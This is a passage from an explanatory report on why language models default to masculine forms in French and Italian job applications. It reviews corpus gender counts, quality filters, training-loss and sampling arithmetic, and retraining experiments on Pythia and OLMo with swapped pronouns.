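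The Italian completions had another problem, which affected women more than men. The model treated the job title as an object, an abstract thing or a whole profession instead of a person in about 28% of the texts with a feminine subject, compared with about 8% of those with a masculine subject. Feminine job titles in Italian often have a second meaning. For example, "la fisica" can mean a female physicist, but it is also the ordinary word for physics. This is a weakness in handling Italian vocabulary more than an assumption about who does the job.

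### Other tests of later models

Few later studies ask models for job applications in these languages, so the evidence comes from neighbouring tasks.

*Cross-Lingual Gender Bias in LLMs through Workplace Scenario Simulations* (2025) is the closest study to this question. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini wrote 4,050 workplace conversations in French, German and Russian about an employee, such as one a manager wanted to promote. The instructions were in English, and most referred to the employee as "they". The 30 occupations ranged from carpenters to nurses. Masculine forms made up about 60% of all gender markers.

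That figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the program counted gendered articles and adjectives throughout each conversation, assuming that nearly all of them referred to the employee. It would probably count "une équipe" (a team) as feminine and "un projet" (a project) as masculine. In a second analysis, GPT-4o judged some of the conversations and attributed the expertise to a woman in 57.8% of the French cases and to a man in 40%, which would be surprising if most of the employees were men.

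Comparing models within one language is safer, because the grammar is the same for all of them. In French, 66 to 76% of GPT-4o's markers were masculine, depending on the scenario, compared with 56 to 63% for the other two models. In German, all three models were between 56% and 61%. So GPT-4o probably wrote about men more often than the other two models in French, but the study can't show how often.

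Translation tests the default more directly, because the system must choose a gender when the original sentence doesn't indicate one and the target language requires it. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), Llama 2 and the translation model TowerBase chose the masculine in about 85% of the cases with a recognisable gender. TowerInstruct, which had post-training, used the feminine more often, in about 25% of cases. Post-training was associated with a weaker masculine default here, the opposite of the pattern in most of the Italian sentence completions, so its effect seems to depend on the model and the task.

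*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) tested translation from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into languages such as Spanish and French. Every system used masculine forms more often for neutral job titles, though the tendency was stronger for some occupations than for others. The paper attributes this tendency partly to the conventions of the target languages, but concludes that the systems exaggerate the masculine default.

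In German, *GRUFF* (2026) measures how strongly models tie a pronoun to an occupation even when the article and noun call for a different one, which is closer to misgendering. Here a stereotype overrides plain grammatical information, much as in the masculine letters from women with a diploma in construction machinery.

Most of the models in these studies already have successors, so the studies don't show how strong the masculine preference is in a French or Italian cover letter written today. They do show that the preference persisted in models newer than those of 2021 to 2023.

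### Is the masculine just a convention?

A French speaker could reasonably object that "motivé" in these letters is just a conventional masculine placeholder, like the blank for the date, and doesn't show an assumption that the applicant is a man.

The best support for this view comes from Doyen and Todirascu, whose evidence suggests that models use the masculine generic about as much as French writers do. Their six models included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral Small 3. About 28% of the answers to general questions contained a masculine generic. The share was low mainly because many answers don't mention people at all. Among those that do, 69 to 76% contained one, and answers written by people fell in the same range. Inclusive forms such as "vendeur(euse)" (salesperson) made up less than 1% of the nouns for people in both the models' answers and the human ones.

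The rise to about 79% after questions with a masculine generic comes partly from the topic, since a question about "les étudiants" calls for an answer about people. The proportion of masculine generics among all nouns for people is a fairer comparison, and it still rose from 54–59% to 77–80%, depending on the model. This suggests that models follow the user's style to some extent.

So convention probably explains some of the masculine surplus in the French letters. It would account for the surplus in fields with no obvious gender stereotype, such as history (18.7 points), marketing (17.2) and communication (17.0).

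The grammatical rule of defaulting to the masculine can't explain the differences between occupations. The rule is the same for a mason and a hairdresser, so if models were only following it, nearly every letter with a gender marker would be masculine. Instead, feminine letters outnumbered masculine ones in 32 French fields, mostly those that people associate with women. The rule also doesn't explain why xglm used the two genders almost equally often in French.

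The misgendering of women is even harder to reconcile with the masculine convention, which applies when a person's gender is unknown. Once an applicant has written "je suis diplômée", French grammar requires feminine endings for her in the rest of the letter, so "motivé" is a mistake. The Italian sentences that switched from feminine to masculine forms are wrong for the same reason.

Casula and colleagues also found a sign of a male norm in word choice. They listed the words that most distinguished completions about women from those about men. In Italian, "donna" or "donne" (woman, women) was near the top of the list for eight of the nine models. The equivalent words for men weren't on any of the lists. The models often mentioned that a worker was a woman, but didn't do the same for men.

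The masculine also probably does not work as a neutral form in these models. For *L’écriture inclusive dans les invites des modèles de langue* (2026), Ducel, Sato and colleagues asked five small models to name five famous people in each of 49 roles, such as authors or singers, and collected 44,100 answers. With the masculine "auteurs", 80 to 90% of the names were men's, compared with 65 to 72% with "auteurs et autrices", which mentions both sexes. The researchers conclude that the models treat the masculine as referring to men, as many human readers do.

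That conclusion may go slightly too far. "Auteurs et autrices" can also work as a request to include some women, and a model that interpreted "auteurs" as covering everyone might still list mostly men, because more of the famous people in its training text are men. But putting the feminine first, as in "autrices et auteurs", lowered the share of men by another 6 to 19 points although the meaning is the same, so the models' output evidently depended on the form of the words as well as their meaning.

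In a single letter about marketing or history, "motivé" looks the same whether the masculine ending is a placeholder or describes a man. One way to find out would be to let the model sign the letter and see whether it uses a man's name, such as Pierre.

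## Who and what is missing from the training text?

A common explanation for a masculine default is that women are missing from the training text. This can mean three different things:

- Few mentions: the text refers to women less often than to men.
- Few roles: the text mentions women, but seldom as engineers, managers or mechanics.
- Few examples of the right kind of text: the corpus contains little of what the user wants, such as real application letters, writing by people in manual trades, or French.

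If the training text rarely mentions women, a model could write "he" whatever the job, while if it shows women in only a few roles, the model would reproduce occupational stereotypes. A shortage of application letters needn't favour either gender, but the model would have to rely on what it learned from other texts, such as news and biographies. Researchers have counted mentions and roles in several corpora, but the scarcity of application letters is only a presumption.

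### Pronouns and jobs in older corpora

In 2018, Zhao and colleagues examined OntoNotes, a corpus that developers used to train programs to work out who a pronoun refers to. Over 80% of the entities with a gendered pronoun were male. Mentions of men were also more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title from a list of more than 900. Both patterns held across genres. If the corpus mentioned each man and each woman about equally often, it would contain at least eight men with a job title for every woman with one.

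Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, counted pronouns in the corpora behind several early language models. BERT learned from Wikipedia and BooksCorpus, and GPT-2 from a collection of web pages called WebText, of which only a part was public. The researchers counted the sentences that contained "he", "she" or a related form such as "his" or "hers". They then checked which of these sentences also contained one of the 40 jobs from WinoBias, which come with labour statistics. Their counts give the following numbers of "he" sentences for every "she" sentence:

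| Corpus | All sentences | With a male-dominated job | With a female-dominated job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Billion Word Benchmark | 3.3 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| BooksCorpus | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| WebText (partial) | 3.1 | 4.7 | 2.0 |

"He" was more common than "she" in every column, even alongside jobs held mostly by women. The ratio of "he" to "she" was always higher for male-dominated jobs than for female-dominated ones, so these corpora both mention men more often overall and reflect an occupational stereotype. BooksCorpus came closest to balance, which Tan and Celis suggest may be because fiction has more equal numbers of men and women.

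The job columns are approximate. A sentence like "The nurse gave him his medicine" counts as "he" with "nurse", although the man is the patient. The WinoBias list also classes "writer" and "editor" as female-dominated, because women hold 63% and 52% of those jobs in its US statistics. Wikipedia has many articles about male writers, which probably explains why its ratio for female-dominated jobs is so high.

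These counts are now out of date. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) gives the full makeup of a recent training corpus of 1.7 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). About 70% came from general web crawls, 15.5% was computer code, 0.4% was Wikipedia and 0.3% was books. In the short final phase of training, the shares of Wikipedia and books rose to 3.9% and 13.8%, so both still have some influence. But a count of Wikipedia pronouns reveals little about the web pages that make up most of a modern corpus.

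### Men and women in web text

*The Gender-GAP Pipeline* (Muller, Alastruey and colleagues, 2023) measured gender in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. The study counted nouns for people and relatives, such as "man", "mother" and "grandfather", in 100,000 documents per language. In English, the shares were almost equal, with feminine nouns making up 0.120% of all words and masculine nouns 0.115%.

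This result doesn't contradict the pronoun counts, because the list of nouns included no pronouns or jobs. A web page can mention many mothers and daughters without mentioning their occupations. The result does show that women aren't simply missing from the web, at least in English. They may be common in text about families and rarer in text about work, but counting these nouns can't confirm that.

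French, Italian and Spanish leaned masculine in Common Crawl and in both translated collections the researchers tested. Muller and colleagues warn against comparing the size of the gap across languages, since the words don't correspond exactly. Spanish "padres", for example, can mean "fathers" or "parents".

The effect of grammar is easier to see when the same sentences exist in two languages. Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, compared Spanish and English versions of sentences from the European Parliament, news sites and general web pages. In Spanish, they had GPT-4 Turbo label the grammatical gender of every noun and pronoun that referred to a person, which gave four to six masculine words for every feminine one. In English, they counted a short list of words such as "he", "woman" and "girls",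 and the ratio ranged from about 1:1 to 3.4:1.

Since the sentences are translations of each other, they are about the same people, so the difference must come mainly from the grammar and the method. English "doctor" isn't on the list, while Spanish "el doctor" counts as masculine, as does the plural "doctores", even when it refers to a mixed group. On the web pages, the English ratio was 1.07:1, but it came from only 31 gendered words in a sample of 1,000 sentences. The Spanish ratio for the same pages was at least 4:1.

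This difference may still affect a model. A Spanish or French corpus could describe equal numbers of men and women but contain many more masculine forms, because writers also use the masculine for mixed groups and people of unspecified gender. A model trained to predict the next word would learn that masculine forms are common near mentions of jobs, whatever the gender of the people described. This could partly explain the surplus of masculine forms in French and Italian cover letters, though Derner and colleagues didn't test any model's writing.

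### Jobs in the Dolma corpus

To connect a corpus with a model's writing, researchers need access to both. Most developers keep their training text secret, but the Allen Institute for AI published all of Dolma, the corpus of about three trillion tokens used to train its first OLMo models. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) used Dolma in *How Far Can Bias Go?* to trace the link between gender and occupation from the training text to the finished assistant.

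They retrieved a sample of 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and looked for sentences that contained both the occupation and a gendered word, such as "she", "him" or "brother". They then calculated the female share of these gendered words for each occupation.

Only 28 of the 220 occupations leaned female, and "homemaker" leaned furthest, at 84.8%. Women's share was generally lower in the corpus than in US labour statistics, so the actual division of work does not fully explain the imbalance.

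For each sector, Thaler and colleagues calculated the distance from an even split as |p − 0.5|, where p is the female share, so 0 means equal shares and 0.5 means only one gender. Construction scored 0.37, which corresponds to about 13% women. Computing and mathematics scored 0.32, engineering and architecture 0.31, and management 0.30. Sectors that people associate with women were much closer to balance, with 0.10 for administrative support and 0.08 for personal care. This fits a corpus in which jobs are stereotyped by gender and women are underrepresented overall, since the underrepresentation lowers the female share in "women's jobs" and brings it closer to half.

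A sector can score low even when its individual jobs are unbalanced. Cleaning scored 0.02, but it includes both homemakers and janitors, so opposite leanings must have cancelled out. The list of occupations also contains some masculine words, such as "waiter" and "headmaster", which make the corpus look slightly more male than it is. As in the older counts, a gendered word in the same sentence as a job may refer to someone else.

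### From Dolma to the OLMo models

Thaler and colleagues next had the OLMo base model, which was trained on Dolma, complete 23 sentence openings for each occupation, including "On a typical day, the [occupation]" and "I am a/n [occupation], my name is". Some openings praised the worker and others were critical. Using four sampling settings with 50 responses each, the researchers generated about a million texts per model. They kept only texts in which all the gendered words were of one gender.

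Occupations with a higher share of women in the Dolma corpus also had a higher share of women in the base model's texts. This correlation was strong for every type of opening and every sampling setting. The choice of opening and setting explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share.

The base model also wrote about women even less often than the corpus did, by 8.5 percentage points on average. The researchers tested two later versions of the model as well. Developers had trained one on example answers, and had then trained the other further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In both, women's share rose well above its level in Dolma:

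| Sector | Base model | After example answers | After preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, fishing and forestry | −15.7 | +5.5 | +24.4 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Healthcare practitioners | −12.6 | +19.1 | +37.0 |
| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Average of all occupations | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

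(The figures show women's share in the model's texts minus their share in Dolma, in percentage points.)

The 8.5-point fall in the base model may be partly due to a difference in counting. The researchers counted gendered words in Dolma, but in the model's writing they counted whole texts and dropped the mixed ones. Suppose 30% of gendered words are female and every text contains two such words, chosen independently. Then 9% of texts are entirely female and 49% entirely male, so women's share of the texts that are kept is only 16%, even though 30% of the words are female. Real texts usually use one pronoun for each person, so the distortion would be much smaller.

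The correlation is more convincing because it depends on the order of the occupations rather than their exact shares. But it can't show which feature of the text the model learned from. Dolma reflects the real division of work in many ways besides pronouns, including names, descriptions of duties and remarks about who is suited to a job. Experiments that alter the training text can separate these influences better.

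Post-training changed the overall gender balance more than the pattern across jobs. In architecture and engineering, women's share was about 19% in Dolma, 12% in the base model's texts and 70% after both stages of post-training. In construction and repair, which began with very few women, their share rose far less. The final model's texts were on average 0.25 from an even split, the same distance as Dolma, but now mostly because women made up more than half.

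Some of this rise could be due to the prompts. The base model had to finish a sentence about, for example, "the mechanic", while the later versions received requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a/n [occupation]". These two kinds of prompt may well produce different mixes of genders.

The post-training data only partly explains why the model wrote mostly about women. In the example answers, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male, a smaller male majority than in Dolma. The preferred answers were also less skewed towards men than the rejected ones, with an average imbalance of 12.8% compared with 20.4%. Thaler and colleagues suggest that training on these pairs pushed the model away from stereotypical answers. That is plausible, but a model that simply copied its examples would not have written mostly about women.

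The result for the first OLMo model doesn't hold for every base model either. Gadhia and colleagues found that the base version of its successor, OLMo 3, assumed a higher share of women than in US labour statistics for nearly all of 84 occupations. The two studies used different prompts and ways of labelling gender, so the change in training text may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Who writes online, and who gets a biography?

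*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examines who is behind the English pages in Common Crawl, using 10.3 million websites that have a page describing their creator. Three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. The most frequent countries were the United States and the United Kingdom. Among the 2.6 million individuals, the largest occupational group was arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, with 1.1 million sites, compared with 365,000 for computing and 308,000 for education.

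The researchers deliberately left out gender because people seldom state it on such pages and a program could easily get it wrong. The study therefore shows that people in some professions write much more of the web than people in others, but not whether men write more of it than women.

An author's gender would matter more in French than in English, because a French woman who writes "je suis motivée" on her website gives an example of the feminine form a woman needs in a cover letter. If women write less of the French web than men do, the training text will contain fewer such examples, even if French websites describe women and men equally often. This hypothesis is reasonable, but testing it requires a count of first-person text by gender, which none of these corpus studies provides.

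Fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, according to a study by Wagner and colleagues that Thaler and colleagues cite. This fits the pronoun counts, in which sentences with "she" made up about 23% of the total for "he" and "she". Wikipedia generally covers people others have already written about, so its coverage reflects earlier decisions by newspapers and historians about who was worth writing about.

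### What do quality filters remove?

Before training a model, developers remove web pages that look like spam, lists or poor writing, often with a program that scores how closely a page resembles a collection they consider good, such as Wikipedia. Lucy and colleagues applied ten quality and language filters to the websites in their study and looked at whose pages the filters removed.

One test of filters for training text removed the 10% of pages with the lowest scores. If a filter treated all occupations alike, each would lose about 10% of its pages. A copy of GPT-3's filter, which prefers text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, removed 33% of pages from home inspectors' sites, 23% from estate agents' sites and 18% from sites about cleaning services. It removed a much smaller share from journalists' and game developers' sites. All five filters that compared pages with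 a reference collection gave lower scores to less prestigious occupations, although the relationship was weak.

These measurements give some support to the idea that practical occupations are scarce in training text. A model may have plenty of text about cleaners by journalists but little by cleaners themselves. However, the figures don't show how much text remains for each trade after filtering, and developers usually combine several filters.

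It is harder to tell whether filters remove more text about women. The filter trained only on Wikipedia removed about 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma", "mama", "wedding planner" or "dental assistant", twice the overall rate. But it removed the same share of pages by home inspectors. One of the language filters, which are supposed to keep English pages, was more likely to keep pages by people who called themselves "mummy".

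Another set of filtering rules, developed for the model Gopher, removed 47% of the pages on "fashion, women", the largest share of any topic. The pages that the researchers inspected in heavily filtered topics mostly listed products, and removing product listings has little effect on how often a corpus describes women at work. Measuring the filter's effect on those descriptions would require counting gendered words and jobs in the same pages before and after filtering.

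### Application letters and smaller languages

None of these studies counted application letters. Weller and colleagues list their training data by source, such as news, code, web crawls and scientific papers. Any cover letters would be in the web crawls and are not counted separately.

Real application letters are probably rare in the training text because people send them to employers and seldom publish them. Those on the web are probably mostly samples from careers sites. This scarcity doesn't necessarily cause a masculine default. An English sample that ends in "[Your Name]" may not mark gender at all, while a French one may use the masculine generic or offer both forms. A researcher could test this in an open corpus such as Dolma by searching for typical opening sentences, separating real letters from templates, and counting the gender markers in each group.

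Thaler and colleagues report that less than 2% of Dolma is in languages other than English. That could still be a lot of text, since 2% of three trillion tokens is 60 billion, and BERT's entire training text was about 3.3 billion words. But someone who wants a cover letter in Italian depends on only part of it, because all the languages other than English share it, and smaller ones may get very little.

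Filters for English can also remove pages that mix languages. Lucy and colleagues found that one such filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with East Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, although an earlier check had classified all the pages as probably English. Some of the removed pages contained the same text in two languages, and others had many foreign names.

A model trained on few examples of a language might rely more on that language's most common forms, which in French and Italian are masculine, but this is also only a presumption. The multilingual base model xglm had almost no gender gap in French cover letters, so splitting the training text among many languages doesn't always lead to a strong masculine default.

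### Why balanced pronoun counts are not enough

It might seem that developers could solve the problem by adding text about women until "he" and "she" were equally common. That could weaken an overall default, but it wouldn't remove occupational stereotypes. The overall share of "she" in a corpus is an average over all jobs and other contexts:

P(she) = Σ P(context) × P(she | context)

Here P(she | context) is the share of "she" within one context, such as sentences about nurses. Many combinations of these shares give the same average. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about nurses, of which 900 use "she" and 100 use "he", and 1,000 about mechanics, of which 900 use "he" and 100 use "she". The two pronouns are equally common overall, but a model completing a sentence about a mechanic must predict the pronoun in that context, where "he" is nine times as common as "she".

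Suppose a developer repeated the WebText sentences with "she" about three times, until they were as common as those with "he". "He" would still be about 1.5 times as common as "she" next to male-dominated jobs, and "she" would now be about 1.5 times as common as "he" next to female-dominated jobs. The surplus of men would be gone, but the stereotype would be just as strong and easier to see. Adding novels or family blogs with many women could have a similar result, because it would raise the total for "she" without adding many female mechanics. The example answers used to train OLMo 3 have this kind of balance, with 7.7% more female than male words but mostly male associations for the occupations that Gadhia and colleagues checked.

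A developer would therefore have to balance the genders within each job. Even then, other words could give the model a cue about gender, for instance if the female mechanics were always "friendly" and the male ones always "skilled". Counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of each sentence with the genders swapped, deals with both problems. Zhao and colleagues used this method on OntoNotes, first replacing names with neutral codes so that "John went to his house" wouldn't become "John went to her house".

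## How does a skew in the training text become a default in the letter?

A skewed corpus affects a model through the way training scores its predictions. At each position in a text, the training program computes a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the word that actually comes next. Over many steps, the program adjusts the model's settings to minimize the average penalty.

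Suppose a corpus contains many sentences of the form "The applicant described ___ experience", with "his" in 60% of them, "her" in 25% and "their" in 15%. The average penalty is

−[0.60 × ln p(his) + 0.25 × ln p(her) + 0.15 × ln p(their)]

Three imaginary models would score as follows:

| Model | his | her | their | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the corpus | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.94 |
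| Treats the words equally | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.10 |
| Exaggerates the majority | 90% | 5% | 5% | 1.26 |

The training penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Training therefore pushes the model to reproduce the skew rather than reduce it. Exaggerating the skew is also penalised, so if a model's letters are more masculine than its training text, something else must have contributed.

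### From probabilities to a finished letter

The way the software picks words may exaggerate the skew. It can draw a word at random according to the probabilities, or it can favour the likelier words. The temperature setting, T, controls this by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't change, and "his" appears in 60% of the texts. At 0.5, the software squares the probabilities, which gives 0.36, 0.0625 and 0.0225. After rescaling, "his" has a probability of about 81%, "her" 14% and "their" 5%. If the software always picks the most likely word, "his" appears in every text.

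| Setting | his | her | their | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 25% | 15% | 35 points |
| Temperature 0.5 | 81% | 14% | 5% | 67 points |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100 points |

The same model can therefore have a moderate default or an absolute one, depending on the temperature. A temperature above 1 brings the shares closer together, so a model that favours women will assume a woman less often. This might be why the model that Gadhia and colleagues tested did so at higher temperatures.

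The first marker also influences the rest of the letter, because later markers have to agree with it. If a model chose each of five pronouns in a reference independently, with a 60% chance of "he" or "his" each time, fewer than 8% of references would use masculine pronouns throughout. Because the later pronouns follow the first, the share is close to 60%. The French letters that Ducel and colleagues collected fit this pattern, since very few of them were ambiguous.

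Grammatical agreement also makes it hard for a letter to stay gender-neutral. French has many words that can reveal the writer's gender. If each sentence had a 20% chance of containing the first such word (an invented figure), about 89% of letters would have one after ten sentences. A single "motivé" is enough to make the rest of the letter masculine.

### Why scarce subjects suffer more

A model rarely processes exactly the same sentence twice, so it has to estimate most probabilities from similar text. When few documents cover a subject, text about other subjects influences the estimate more. A toy calculation can illustrate this, but only as an analogy, because a neural network doesn't count documents.

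Imagine that a corpus has ten documents about a field, eight of them about women and two about men. In the corpus as a whole, 70% of the people are men, and this general pattern counts as much as fifty documents. The combined estimate of men's share in the field is

(2 + 0.70 × 50) / (10 + 50) = 37 / 60 ≈ 62%

The estimate is mostly male, although four fifths of the text about the field is about women. More documents in the same proportions would change the result:

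| Documents about the field | About women | Estimated share of men |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 62% |
| 100 | 80 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 22% |

The estimate passes 50% at about 33 documents. That number depends entirely on the weight of fifty, which is arbitrary.

When a field has little training text, the estimate moves towards the general pattern, whichever gender that favours. Ten documents that were all about men would give an estimate of 75% men, because the general pattern includes some women. If most people in the corpus were women, scarcity would move the estimate towards women. By this analogy, rare fields should therefore show a stronger overall default and a weaker occupational stereotype than common ones. The French cover letters could be used to test this, but someone would first have to measure how much training text there was about each of the 203 fields.

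Speech translation provides some evidence that models learn a general pattern. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied systems that translate spoken English into Spanish, French or Italian. When a speaker says "I have become a student", an Italian translation needs "diventato" for a man or "diventata" for a woman. The researchers chose systems trained only on one public collection so that they could count how often each form appeared in it. For the words they examined, an average of 68 to 72% of occurrences were masculine.

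They then checked whether the main system simply chose the form that was more common for each word. Its choices in the three languages add up as follows:

| More common form in training | Cases | System chose the masculine |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 1,043 | 58% |
| Feminine | 109 | 47% |

A word's own balance of masculine and feminine forms in the training text made a difference of only about 11 points. Conti and colleagues conclude that the systems learn that masculine forms are generally more common, and don't memorise the balance for each word.

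This supports the analogy less than it seems to, because the systems had the speaker's voice as input. The main one gave the correct form for 77 to 81% of the words that referred to women and 91 to 94% of those that referred to men, so it must have relied on the voice in most cases. A written request for a cover letter contains no such clue. The researchers therefore also removed the sound to test which form the system favoured from its knowledge of the target language alone, and it strongly favoured the masculine. That test is closer to a chatbot's situation, but it doesn't settle the question either, because the masculine was the more common form in about 90% of the cases. A system that chose the more common form of each word would also have chosen the masculine nearly every time.

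When a second group of systems in the same study failed to use the speaker's voice as evidence of gender, they defaulted to the masculine. They gave the correct form for only 39 to 50% of the women's words, but for 73 to 77% of the men's.

### An artificial French corpus

Researchers can test these ideas more cleanly by inventing the training text. For *Using Artificial French Data to Understand the Emergence of Gender Bias*, Conti and Wisniewski (2023) wrote rules that generate simple French-like sentences, and trained small models on 10,000 of them at a time. The rules determine how often each noun appears with a masculine or feminine article or adjective, and how often it appears with words that fit both genders, such as "chaque" (each) in "chaque artiste". The sentences are grammatical but meaningless, so the text contains no stereotypes about nurses or mechanics.

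To find out which gender a model had assigned to a noun, the researchers trained a probe, a small program that predicts "masculine" or "feminine" from the model's internal numbers. They tested it on nouns that weren't in its training set, so it couldn't succeed by memorising the answers.

Some of the nouns could refer to either gender and appeared with feminine words 75% of the time during training. When the test sentence gave no clue to gender, the probe classified these nouns as feminine in 61% of cases. The model had learned a weaker version of the skew, which resembles the toy calculation where the general pattern is an even split. This also fits the penalty formula, which does not reward a model for exaggerating a skew.

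The experiment also gives modest support to the idea about scarcity. When the sentence gave no clue to a noun's gender, the probe identified it correctly for 73.9% of the rarest quarter of nouns, compared with 77.3% of the most common quarter. Rarity made little difference when an article or adjective revealed the gender, with accuracy at about 98% for both rare and common nouns.

The probe almost always classified a noun as masculine when it stood next to a masculine word, even if the noun had mostly appeared as feminine in training. Real models follow context much less reliably, as the misgendering in the French cover letters shows. The artificial task was easier because the clue was right beside the noun instead of several sentences earlier, and no occupational stereotypes competed with it.

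The result that fits least well comes from varying the overall gender balance of the corpus. Conti and Wisniewski created five kinds of corpus, with the share of feminine noun phrases ranging from 50% down to 10%, and trained 20 models on each. They tested the models on nouns whose gender could not be inferred from the training text. If a model falls back on the general pattern, it should treat most of these nouns as masculine when 90% of the noun phrases in its corpus are masculine.

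They measured this with a score:

2 × (share of nouns assigned to the majority gender) − 1

A model that assigned 70% of the nouns to the majority gender would score 0.4, and one with no preference would score 0. The scores varied widely within each group of 20 models, with some models leaning towards the majority gender and others towards the minority. The balance of the corpus had no substantial effect, and even a perfectly balanced corpus could produce a model with a clear preference.

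This is a problem for the simple explanation that a model picks up a masculine default because its training text contains more men. The researchers suggest that the first examples a model is trained on might have an outsized influence, in which case the outcome would depend partly on chance.

Another possible explanation is that the model could not reduce its training penalty by guessing the majority gender, because the tested nouns never appeared next to a word that marked gender. In a French cover letter, the model has to choose an ending after "je suis motiv" (-é or -ée), and during training it was penalized for predicting the wrong one. A test of which gendered word the model writes might therefore have shown a larger effect than the probe did.

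The models were also tiny, and 10,000 artificial sentences are a poor substitute for a trillion words of web text. Still, models trained on the same kind of corpus varied enough that a researcher who trains one model on balanced text and one on skewed text could easily mistake chance for an effect of the text.

### Retraining on altered pronouns

Thaler and colleagues found a correlation between bias in the Dolma corpus and bias in the OLMo models. Showing that the text causes the bias requires changing real training text, keeping everything else the same and retraining the model. This is expensive, and it requires a model whose developers have published the training text and saved copies of the model during training.

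Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, built 16 models for this kind of experiment. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same English text in the same order. For four of them, the researchers started from a copy saved shortly before the end of training and repeated the last 7% of the training, about 21 billion tokens, with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. They also repeated the last 21%, or 63 billion tokens, in this way for a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

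Two tests measured stereotyping. One was a version of WinoBias in which the model answers whether "him" or "her" could replace an occupation such as "the librarian" in a sentence. A score of 1 means the model always chooses the stereotypical pronoun, and 0.5 means it does so half the time. The other test, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model assigns the higher probability to the more stereotypical of two sentences.

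The change reduced stereotypical choices on WinoBias in models of every size. The largest of the four models, with 6.9 billion parameters, chose the pronoun that went against the stereotype more often than not. Scores on CrowS-Pairs also fell, most clearly for the larger models, which had started out more biased. The researchers plot these results without giving exact scores. On a test of general language ability, the altered models did almost as well as the originals.

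Since the two versions of each model differ only in the pronouns in the text used near the end of training, the experiment is good evidence that pronouns in the text influence the bias. It is less clear what kind of bias changed. The researchers replaced pronouns in one direction only, so the altered text hardly ever referred to a man as "he". A model that learned from this to answer "her" to every question would score about 0.5 on WinoBias, because about half of the stereotypical answers are "her". It would look unbiased while having a strong feminine default. The largest model scored below 0.5, which is harder to explain in this way, so it must have changed in some other respect as well.

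The experiment also changed the text only at the end of training, where the change may have had more effect than it would have had earlier. Nobody retrained a whole Pythia model on the altered text.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made more selective changes. They worked with OLMo 2, for which the Allen Institute for AI has published the training text and intermediate copies, and used models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Their method has three steps:

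1. Choose test sentences on which a saved copy of the model shows the bias, such as WinoBias sentences where it favours a man for a certain profession.
2. Find the documents in the preceding stretch of training text that mention those professions.
3. Swap the gender of the pronouns in these documents, and repeat that stretch of training.

The researchers did this separately for professions where the model favoured men and those where it favoured women:

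| Bias to reduce | Model size | Test sentences | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards men | 1 billion | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| Towards men | 7 billion | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| Towards women | 1 billion | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Towards women | 7 billion | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The researchers altered fewer than 1% of the tokens, yet the bias fell in all four experiments. It did not disappear in any of them. Like the Pythia study, this one shows the effect sizes in a chart without listing exact values.

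These results are more informative about stereotypes than the Pythia ones. Nadkarni and colleagues changed pronouns only in documents about particular professions, and this reduced biases towards both men and women. A general shift towards "she" couldn't have reduced a bias towards women.

The researchers noticed that repeating the same training on the same text gave slightly different models, apparently because of how the work is divided among many processors. They therefore ran each version several times, including the one with the original text, and compared the averages. The repeat runs were especially important because the researchers had selected the sentences for being biased, and some would probably have looked less biased on a second run anyway. But 18 test sentences is a very small number, and the changes covered only a short stretch near the beginning of training, so the effect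 might have faded by the end.

### Why did some of the bias remain?

Nadkarni and colleagues ran similar experiments on facts that suggest why changing the obvious documents isn't enough. To test how a model learns that Paris is the capital of France, for instance, they replaced the documents that mentioned both names. The model then got fewer of the affected facts right, but it was still 31 to 67 points more accurate than if it had always given the most common answer. The learning disappeared completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either name, which made up 17 to 44% of all documents, compared with at most 5% in the narrower version.

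Something similar could be true of gender. A document about a nurse that contains no pronouns can still connect nursing with caring for children, and other documents connect caring for children with women. Swapping the pronouns near "nurse" would leave both links in place, along with names and words such as "mother" and "businessman". This could help explain why the models in AIhub's report favoured "he" or "she" in sentences without gendered associations, but so far this is a guess.

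Earlier training is another possible reason. The models had already trained on thousands of batches of ordinary documents before the researchers changed the text, and a short period of training on altered documents may not have been enough to undo what they had learned.

Finding the right documents is also difficult. In the experiments on facts, the researchers used GPT-5 to check samples of the documents their search methods selected. It classified between 10% and 61% of them as containing enough information to answer the question, depending on the test and the method. A search for professions has a similar weakness, since many of the pronouns in a document that mentions a nurse may refer to other people.

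### Where does a model store the association?

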